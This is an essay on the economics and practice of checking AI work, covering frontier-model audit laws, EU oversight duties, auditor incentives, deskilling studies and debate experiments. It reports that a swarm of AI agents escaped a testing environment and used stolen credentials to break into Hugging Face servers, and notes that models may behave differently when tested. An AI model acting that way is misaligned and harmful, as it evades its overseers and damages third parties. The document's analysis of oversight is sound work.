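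DeMillo and Lipton have argued since 1979 that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticizing and reusing it. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), they say they think a flood of unreadable AI proofs will exhaust the attention this requires. Their argument doesn't cast much doubt on a theorem that several proof-checking kernels have verified. It is more convincing about understanding, because mathematicians can't learn from a kernel's check why a theorem is true or what to do with it.

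### Why other work is harder to check this way

Mathematicians agreed on most of their definitions long before they had proof assistants, and a theorem's truth doesn't depend on facts that someone has to collect. Few other professions have either advantage.

For the memo about the client who sold her house, a programmer could write the depreciation rule in Lean and prove that a calculation follows it. But no proof can establish that the client lived in the house for two years. Tax law also uses words such as "reasonable", which courts interpret case by case. And a memo can get the law right without answering the question that worries the client. Defining a correct memo exactly would take most of the knowledge needed to check one, and any mistake in the definition would affect every memo the firm checked against it.

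Software falls somewhere in between. Engineers have formally verified compilers and cryptographic libraries, where they can specify fairly exactly what the program must do. This is harder for an ordinary website. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a blogging site written entirely in Lean, but test suites define what the site has to do, and the author proved only a few of its properties.

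## Auditors and human overseers required by law

A law can require somebody to check things that no program can prove, such as that a tax memo answers the client's question or that an AI company manages its risks well. This creates demand for checking even where the buyer would rather not pay for it. A law can also limit who may do the checking, as licences do for signing tax returns. The AI rules adopted so far create a fair amount of demand but restrict supply very little.

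### Illinois: a yearly audit from 2028

In 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of the companies that build the most powerful AI models, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The bill, SB 315, passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their processes work.

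The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit rule to "large frontier developers", companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, called a framework. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, for example because a model helped someone make a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control.

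Starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first meets the definition, whichever is later, a large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, without redactions, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict any notes.

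The lead auditor signs a report on whether the company substantially complied, where it departed from the rules and how good its internal controls are. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials are also entitled only to a redacted version. A company that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, so the fine alone is a weak reason to comply.

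### The White House Accord

The federal equivalent is voluntary and comes sooner. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it calls for:

- controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
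- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work
- a committee of independent board members who receive everyone's reports

The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX met officials. They agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also aim to hold the board committee's first meeting by the end of January.

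The auditors will therefore start work a month before the standards they are supposed to check are due, and the companies will write those standards themselves. No date has been set for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, so a company that misses a deadline breaks only a public promise.

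Even so, the Accord sharply increases demand for auditors. Six of the richest companies in the world gave themselves 28 days to hire from a small pool, which is too little time to train more. Early fees are therefore likely to be high and a poor guide to later fees.

### Human overseers in Europe

The EU's AI Act creates a different kind of demand by requiring human oversight of each "high-risk" system, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a public benefit. Under Article 14, the system's design must let the people overseeing it understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of the organisation that uses the system, called the deployer. The central duty is to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

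This writes the overseer's authority into law, but the Act requires no licence or examination and leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. A supermarket chain that uses AI to rank job applicants, for example, can appoint a personnel manager who already knows what makes a good cashier, train her on the software and tell her in writing that she may reject its rankings. Nobody can gain that authority through practice, but her employer can grant it quickly. The rule adds a duty to her job and is unlikely to create a separate profession.

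Article 14, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, bars deployers from acting on certain biometric identifications, such as a face matched from a distance, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed them. Police and border authorities can be exempt where the requirement is disproportionate under the law.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as the one that ranks applicants, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Many of the technical standards that companies are supposed to follow are still unfinished. The amendment did not change the sentence about competence, training and authority,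 but it weakened a broader duty to train staff. Companies now have to take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, rather than ensure that it is sufficient.

### What an audit of a frontier developer involves

Suppose a developer's framework promises extra security before it releases any model that can complete more than half of a set of 40 hacking tasks. The company tested its latest model, recorded 14 successes, or 35%, and released it without the extra security. A thorough audit would go roughly like this:

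1. The auditor confirms that she has no financial ties to the company, and agrees which documents, staff and models she can use.
2. She compares the published framework with the ten topics that Illinois requires, such as thresholds for dangerous abilities and the protection of unreleased models from theft.
3. She collects evidence that the company followed its framework. For this model, she looks for the test results, their date and the name of the person who approved the release.
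4. She tests the model herself to see whether 35% was a fair measure of its ability.
5. She tests the controls, for instance by staging a forbidden action to see whether the company's monitoring notices it.
6. She decides which departures from the framework matter, then writes and signs the report.

Steps 2 and 3 mostly follow a checklist. A lawyer or an accountant with no background in AI could do them after some preparation, and an AI agent could search the company's records for missing approvals. Step 1 is also familiar work for any auditor.

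Step 4 needs a much rarer skill. The company may have tried each task only once, with a plain prompt. If the model solves a task 10% of the time, one attempt will probably fail, but the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. A criminal who loses nothing by failing can try 20 times. With repeated attempts and better tools, the auditor might get the model to solve 24 of the 40 tasks, or 60%, which would mean the company should have added the extra security.

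This is elicitation, the same skill that ordinary users now pick up within months, but it is harder for an auditor. A user can stop when the answer is good enough. An auditor who gets a low score has to work out whether the model can't do the task or she hasn't found the way to make it. Only a success can settle that, because failures never quite prove that the model lacks the ability. The model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

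Software that rewrites prompts by trial and error can do part of the search for prompts when a computer can score the result, as it can for most hacking tasks. It helps much less in tests involving biological weapons, where someone who knows virology has to judge whether the model's advice would work.

The Illinois law doesn't explicitly require steps 4 and 5. It calls for a detailed assessment of internal controls and otherwise refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which are still developing for frontier AI. The law will create work for people who can follow a checklist if accepted practice is to read documents, but for a small number of specialists if auditors are also expected to test models.

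### Who could do it now

The organisations that already test frontier models are small. METR, a non-profit in California that measures what AI agents can do, had a few dozen staff in 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute, one of the largest government bodies of its kind, had more than 100 technical staff that year, but it isn't for hire.

The wider industry is much bigger. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology estimated in *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) that 524 firms supplied AI assurance, a broad term for measuring and checking AI systems, and employed about 12,570 people. But only 84 of the firms specialised in assurance, and much of the work concerned everyday questions such as whether a hiring tool treats men and women equally. The estimate is two years old, and it doesn't show how many of these people could find the hidden abilities of a frontier model.

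The number of specialists the new rules require is also small. If each of the Accord's six companies needed ten of them for three months a year, the audits would take 180 months of work, or 15 full-time jobs. If all six companies wanted their audits at once, they would need 60 people. These numbers are invented, but even if they are several times too low, frontier auditing will employ far fewer people than translation or code review. Europe's rules will involve many more people, and how many depends on how much one overseer can supervise, which the next section works out.

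### Why accountants are paid for routine checks

Much of a financial auditor's work needs little skill. To check that a company has $2 million in the bank, for example, a junior auditor asks the bank and compares its reply with the company's books. Clients still pay professional rates for this work because it is part of an audit that the law allows few people to sign.

US companies that sell shares to the public have had to publish independently audited accounts since the 1930s. Only licensed accountants may sign the audit, and a licence takes years of study, an examination and supervised experience. If the documents for a new share issue contain false accounts, investors can sue the auditor. The audit firm therefore has its own reason to do the dull checks, and it charges for the risk of being sued.

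The strictest rules on auditor independence followed the collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001, after its accounts turned out to be badly misleading. In 2000 its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million for the audit and another $27 million for other work there. Andersen stopped auditing public companies in 2002. Congress responded by barring auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and by setting up a regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, to inspect their work.

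Illinois has copied only some of this:

| | Auditor of a US public company | Auditor under Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Required | None, only "demonstrated competence" |
| Liability | Investors can sue over accounts in a new share issue | The Act's penalties fall on the developer |
| Independence | Many other services to the client banned | No financial interest in each other, no fee tied to results |
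| Change of auditor | Lead partner replaced every five years | No rule |
| Inspection | A federal regulator reviews samples of audits | No inspector of auditors |

Without a licensing requirement, any consulting firm that hires a few safety researchers can compete for the work, and pay for the checklist parts should fall quickly. A licence would slow that fall, but introducing one now would be risky because so few people can test a frontier model, and an examination designed by accountants or lawyers could exclude many of them.

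### Do required audits become a formality?

A company that buys an audit because the law requires one may prefer an auditor who finds nothing, whereas a client who buys a translation wants it to be good even if she can't judge it. In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Each company also sets its own thresholds, so a company that promises little can pass easily.

Earlier rules give this worry some support. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to publish yearly bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools fall under the law, so the missing reports don't prove that anyone broke it, but job applicants learned very little from the law. In 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023, the US accounting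 regulator found that even licensed auditors had not gathered enough evidence for some part of their opinion. The regulator deliberately picks many risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

Whether auditors report truthfully depends on who chooses them, who pays them and whether anybody repeats their work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Industrial plants there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other technicians remeasure some of the same chimneys. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants then cut their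 pollution.

The experiment is strong evidence that badly designed audits can be fixed. The same fix may not work as well for AI, because a second technician can repeat a chimney reading in an hour, while two skilled evaluators may honestly disagree about what a model can do. But central payment and random assignment of auditors don't depend on easy measurement, and neither Illinois nor the Accord has adopted them. Until somebody does, a careful auditor risks losing next year's contract to a more lenient one.

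### Skill without access

An auditor also depends on people inside the company, who know which records matter and which tests failed. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how easily that connection can break. In July the company had revealed that a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

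On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, an Associated Press report (Chan, 2026), gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It added that its work requires a high degree of trust, but did not give further details of what the three had done.

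Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that advanced models can still be monitored. According to a letter from the three, he had carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, addressed to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three also said they feared that the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged employees from disagreeing openly.

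The public record doesn't show who is right. A company with valuable secrets, some of them dangerous in the wrong hands, needs rules about what its staff tell outsiders. But even if the dismissals were justified, an employee who has watched three colleagues lose their jobs may well tell the next investigator less, and METR's skill would not help it assess a failed test that nobody mentioned.

The Illinois law would have solved only part of this problem. It entitles auditors to "materials", which may not include conversations with staff. It also protects safety employees from retaliation if they have reasonable cause to report a serious danger or a violation of the Act, but only when they report it to the state, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. That doesn't include outside auditors, so an employee who warned one would have to look for protection in another law.

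## Who can supervise AI, and how many people it takes

A law that requires oversight achieves little if too few people can provide it. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that such a shortage will limit how much the economy gains from AI. More computing power keeps lowering the cost of having a machine do a task, but not the cost of the human time needed to verify the result.

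### Why checking could become the bottleneck

Suppose the tax adviser charges $150 an hour and takes half an hour to check an AI's memo, so each check costs $75. If the AI costs $100 a memo, the total is $175. If it costs $1, the total is $76, and cheaper AI can lower that by at most another $1. In a 1,600-hour work year, the adviser can check at most 3,200 memos, however many the AI writes.

The core of the paper is a pair of equations, given here in words:

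cost to automate = difficulty of the task ÷ computing power

cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay ÷ expert's experience

The feedback delay, the time before a mistake becomes obvious, ranges from milliseconds for code that won't run to years for a business investment. Catalini and colleagues treat this delay as a cost even when the check is quick, because the checker remains responsible for the mistake until somebody discovers it. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee how a decision will turn out.

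A firm uses AI for a task when it costs less than a worker, and pays to check the output only when checking costs less than the firm is willing to spend. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check are in what the paper calls the "Runaway Risk Zone". Firms may use AI for them anyway, because other people bear part of the damage. Legal liability can shrink this zone, because a firm that has to pay for its mistakes will spend more on checking.

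Good checkers may also become scarcer. People learn to judge work partly by doing the routine parts of it, and Catalini and colleagues use the term "missing junior loop" for what happens when AI takes those parts over. In their simplest model:

long-run experience = (yearly hours of routine work + yearly hours of simulated practice) ÷ share of experience lost each year

For example, an accountant might do 1,000 hours of routine work a year and lose a tenth of her experience each year as she forgets things or the rules change. Her experience would level off at 10,000 hours, where gains and losses balance. If AI took over 80% of the routine work, her successors would level off at 2,000 hours, and at the same wage their checks would cost five times as much. Simulated practice could replace the missing 800 hours a year, but somebody would have to pay for it.

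As evidence, the paper cites a study that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22–25 in occupations exposed to AI. The decline fits the first step of the argument, but it is too early to know whether the next generation of senior staff will be worse at checking.

The "codifier's curse" applies to any expert whose corrections help train her replacement, not only to people paid to grade AI answers. Refusing to help does her little good, because a competitor with similar knowledge will probably accept payment to help instead.

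### Has checking stayed expensive?

Proof assistants, model graders and AI code reviewers have already made some checking much easier. Catalini and colleagues accept that some fields, such as mathematical proofs and protein folding, have "easy verification".

The cost of checking has barely fallen where checking depends on meaning or on judgment that nobody has written down, as in careful reviews of translations or research proposals. The assumption that this cost barely falls is therefore reasonable for much professional work, but too broad for the whole economy.

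In the model, firms can also use AI to check work, at a cost that falls as computing power grows. So the bottleneck depends less on the cost of checking than on whether people can trust AI checkers. Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI checker will have the same blind spots as the AI whose work it checks, especially if both learned from the same data. Their model includes a penalty for this, which they assume is large but don't measure.

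Suppose an agent makes 1,000 mistakes and a checker misses 10% of them, so 100 remain. A second checker that also misses 10%, independently of the first, leaves only 10. But if the second checker has nearly the same blind spots as the first, it might miss 80 of the remaining 100, so the firm pays for a second check that catches only 20 more mistakes.

AI reviewers can share blind spots. Every AI code reviewer in the earlier test approved the same faulty condition, but one example doesn't show how common this is. The codifier's curse also makes a lasting bottleneck less likely, because experts' corrections can train AI to check work as well as to do it, as translators' error marks have already done.

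### Patients who consulted chatbots

Oversight would be easier to provide if ordinary users could do it. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested a basic part of this in an Oxford-led trial, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 UK adults invented medical cases, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Each participant chose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each case, and four others had supplied the relevant conditions.

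The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. When the chatbots received the full cases directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same chatbots did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group, which had no assigned chatbot, did so 47% of the time, according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*. The chatbots alone chose the right action in 56.3% of cases, while every group of people did so in about 43%.

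Users failed to elicit some of the chatbots' knowledge. A relevant condition came up in only about 69% of the conversations, often because the user had left out symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the first message gave only part of the necessary information.

The rest of the loss came from poor checking, as users often left a relevant condition out of their answers even when the chatbot had mentioned it. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions users finally listed, 38.7% were relevant, hardly better than if users had picked from the chatbots' suggestions at random.

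These participants were acting out an illness, and someone with a real headache might describe it better. The models tested were also old. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (August 2026) still relies on the Oxford figures, which suggests that nobody had repeated the trial with newer models by then.

The closest later study suggests that better design can reduce the first problem. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) had 13,917 Fitbit users describe their own symptoms to one of five versions of a Google chatbot. Versions that interviewed the user were on average about 28% more accurate than one that let the user lead. An answer counted as accurate if its five suggestions included the diagnosis the user reported getting from a doctor or other clinician. The study therefore doesn't show whether users could tell which of the five suggestions was right. It also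 used an old model, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Doctors who read the same conversations made less accurate lists than the chatbot did. The doctors couldn't ask their own questions, as they would with a patient, but neither could a doctor who supervises a chatbot by reading its transcripts.

Newer models still have trouble drawing out the facts of a difficult case. *Hx2Dx* (2026) had seven models question a simulated patient in each of 1,000 published cases, and the best model reached a fully or partly correct diagnosis in 54.4% of them. But Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients poorly predicted how real people would do.

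### Why good results with AI don't prove good supervision

Some medical training seems to help people use AI. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a randomized trial with 68 students. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. But a student who copied every answer from a good model would also do well, so the trial doesn't show whether these students would notice a bad answer.

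*Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students* describes a small trial of emergency training in which teams with a language model were no faster or more accurate overall than teams without one. In 3 of the 18 scenarios, every team with the model chose a wrong answer, while the other teams generally did better. The teams with the model often let the model decide.

*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* summarizes Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments in medicine and other fields. People with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average the combination did slightly worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Adding a human to an AI that is better than the human can therefore lower average accuracy. A firm might still want a human to stop rare disasters, which barely affect the average.

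### Doctors who got used to AI

Experts may also lose the skill they need for checking if they rely on AI every day. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for growths on a video of the bowel, and software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In a 2025 study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared colonoscopies that Polish doctors did without AI before they began using such software routinely with those they did without it afterward.

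The share of these procedures in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, HMP Global Learning Network reports. Given the margin of error, the fall could be as small as 1.6 percentage points or as large as 10.5. Romańczyk told the press that the result surprised him and that over-reliance on AI may explain part of it (Fortune, 2025). But the study was observational, and a researcher quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) cautioned that other factors might have influenced the findings.

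Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
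| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the only clear change was that inexperienced doctors improved while they had AI. They showed no clear gain or loss once it was removed. They had found more polyps with the software but had not learned to do so alone. Similarly, programmers in an earlier experiment finished their tasks with AI but learned less about the code.

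A small loss of skill would fit the results of both studies, despite their different conclusions. The margins of error in the Norwegian study allow for a fall of roughly five percentage points in either group, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures after their period with AI. The Norwegian doctors also did only about 130 procedures each with AI, so years of daily use could have a larger effect.

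### Helping weaker judges with debate

Researchers have also looked for ways to help people judge AI answers that they lack the knowledge to check alone. In one method, called debate, two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Researchers hope that the copy arguing for the correct answer will expose errors the judge would have missed.

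*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 non-experts. Each chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technical development, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. About half started with a false belief about the subject. For comparison, some people questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the true statement in half of the prepared cases and the false one in the rest.

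| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Single AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one human judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate clearly helped, but even with a leading model on each side, a single judge's accuracy was only about eight percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues calculated the group votes afterwards from individual judgments. When people actually discussed the debate with one another, their accuracy didn't improve further.

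People had some idea of when they were right. After a debate, they were at least 85% confident in only 27.6% of their judgments, and 75% of those were correct. A company could accept those judgments and send the rest to experts, but one in four of the accepted judgments would still be wrong.

Debate helped weaker AI judges less reliably. It raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Discussion among seven copies of the same model slightly lowered accuracy, from 50.9% to 48.1%, while discussion in panels drawn from several models raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the mix of models may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result fits the warning about shared blind spots and suggests that using checkers from different developers could partly address them.

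Other evidence on debate is mixed. Carro and colleagues cite earlier work in which debate did not consistently beat a judge answering alone, unless the debaters had information the judge lacked. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarizes a 2025 study of four oversight games, including debate. For a given gap in ability, debate succeeded most often, but success rates in all four games fell as the supervised system became stronger. Debate may therefore help least with the strongest systems, which most need supervision.

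### Counting the reviewers

The number of people that oversight takes can be worked out from a simple formula:

people needed = tasks × share reviewed × hours per review ÷ hours in a work year

For illustration, if AI does one billion tasks a year, each review takes 10 minutes and each reviewer works 1,600 hours a year, then one person can do 9,600 reviews a year. Reviewing 1% of the tasks would take about 1,040 people. Reviewing all of them would take about 104,000, more than three times as many as work on Mercor's platform in a week.

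If the AI fails at 1 task in 10,000, it fails 100,000 times a year. Even if the 1,040 people recognise every failure they see, they would catch only about 1,000 by checking a random 1% of the tasks, and would miss the other 99,000.

It takes far fewer people to find out how often the AI fails. If the failure rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen tasks contain no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when n is about 3/p. So if reviewers find no failures in n randomly chosen tasks, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

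They therefore need 30,000 reviews without a failure to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, which would take about three people a year (5,000 hours). The formula doesn't include the total number of tasks, so three people would also be enough for a trillion tasks, just as a poll of a large country needs no more respondents than a poll of a small one. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, they will find three failures on average and usually won't be able to show that the AI meets the target.

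The number of people needed therefore depends mainly on whether the aim is to catch every failure or to estimate how often failures occur. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to resort to sampling, and point out that people will verify a shrinking share of the work as AI does more of it. People will then catch a smaller share of the failures, but they can still estimate the failure rate just as precisely.

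A company deciding whether to buy an AI system mostly needs to know its average error rate, but a low average doesn't help a job applicant whom the software wrongly rejects. She needs someone to catch that mistake, and Europe's rules on human oversight are partly meant to protect people like her. If a supermarket chain gets 96,000 applications a year and spends ten minutes checking each, it needs ten overseers. Checking face matches takes twice as many people where the law requires two people to confirm each match separately.

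### What changes the numbers

The table shows how the starting figures respond to three changes, one at a time:

| | Review every task | Review 1% | Show that failures are rarer than the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures (target 1 in 10,000) | 104,000 people | 1,040 | 3 |
| AI help cuts a review to 2 minutes | 20,800 | 208 | Less than 1 |
| Ten times as many tasks | 1,040,000 | 10,400 | 3 |
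| Target of 1 in a million | 104,000 | 1,040 | 310 |

AI can help more by choosing what people review than by speeding up their reviews. Suppose an AI checker flags 1% of tasks and that 1% contains 90% of the failures. The 1,040 reviewers can then catch as many as 90,000 failures a year instead of 1,000.

But the checker may have a blind spot and flag only half of the failures. To find out, people also have to review a random sample of the tasks it passed. In a sample of 300,000, they can expect to find about three failures if the checker misses a tenth of all failures, and about 15 if it misses half. Reviewing the sample takes only 31 more people, so it is worth doing.

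Sampling takes far more reviews when failures are rare. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100 million would take 300 million reviews, which would require about 31,000 people. For catastrophic failures this rare, it makes more sense to try to provoke them, as a good auditor does when testing a model.

As the number of tasks grows, the sample needed to verify a given failure rate stays the same, but the acceptable rate falls. With ten times as many tasks, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 produces a million failures a year instead of 100,000. To show that the number of failures hasn't grown, reviewers would have to show that the rate is ten times lower, which takes about 31 people instead of three.

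Three people are also enough for only one version of one system, with one mix of tasks. An AI that rarely fails overall may fail often at a kind of task that hardly appears in the sample. If a company wants the same assurance for each of 100 kinds of task and releases four new versions a year, it needs 12 million reviews a year, or 1,250 people.

All these figures assume that reviewers recognise every failure they see. If they notice half, 30,000 reviews in which they find no failures show only that the rate is below 1 in 5,000. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, a full-time reviewer would see about one failure a year, and staying alert for something so rare is hard. Managers can plant known failures among the tasks to measure how many the reviewers notice.

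### A few experts or a broad public

A company that wants to know its failure rate can afford excellent reviewers. At the tax adviser's $150 an hour, the 5,000 hours of review would cost $750,000, or less than a tenth of a cent for each of the billion tasks. Reviewing every task at that rate would cost $25 billion.

A small group is easier to train deliberately, even if AI has taken over the routine work that once produced experts. But it is also easier for an employer to pressure, and its members may all overlook the same kind of mistake. A second group, hired by somebody else, could repeat the reviews. This would take only three more people, so cost is a weak reason for relying on one group.

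Reviewing every task would require so many people that most of them probably couldn't be experts. The debate experiment shows why this is a problem when failures are rare. Suppose groups of non-experts judged all billion tasks and were right 65% of the time, whether or not a task had failed. They would catch 65,000 of the 100,000 failures but also raise about 350 million false alarms, so experts would then have to look at more than a third of all the tasks.

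The public can still help with failures that people notice for themselves. A client knows when she lived in her house, so she may spot wrong dates in a tax memo that an expert would miss. Complaints from users are easy to collect, and they increase with the number of tasks. But users rarely complain about a mistake they can't recognise, such as a missing warning in a translated leaflet, so a company that relied on complaints alone would underestimate how often its AI fails.
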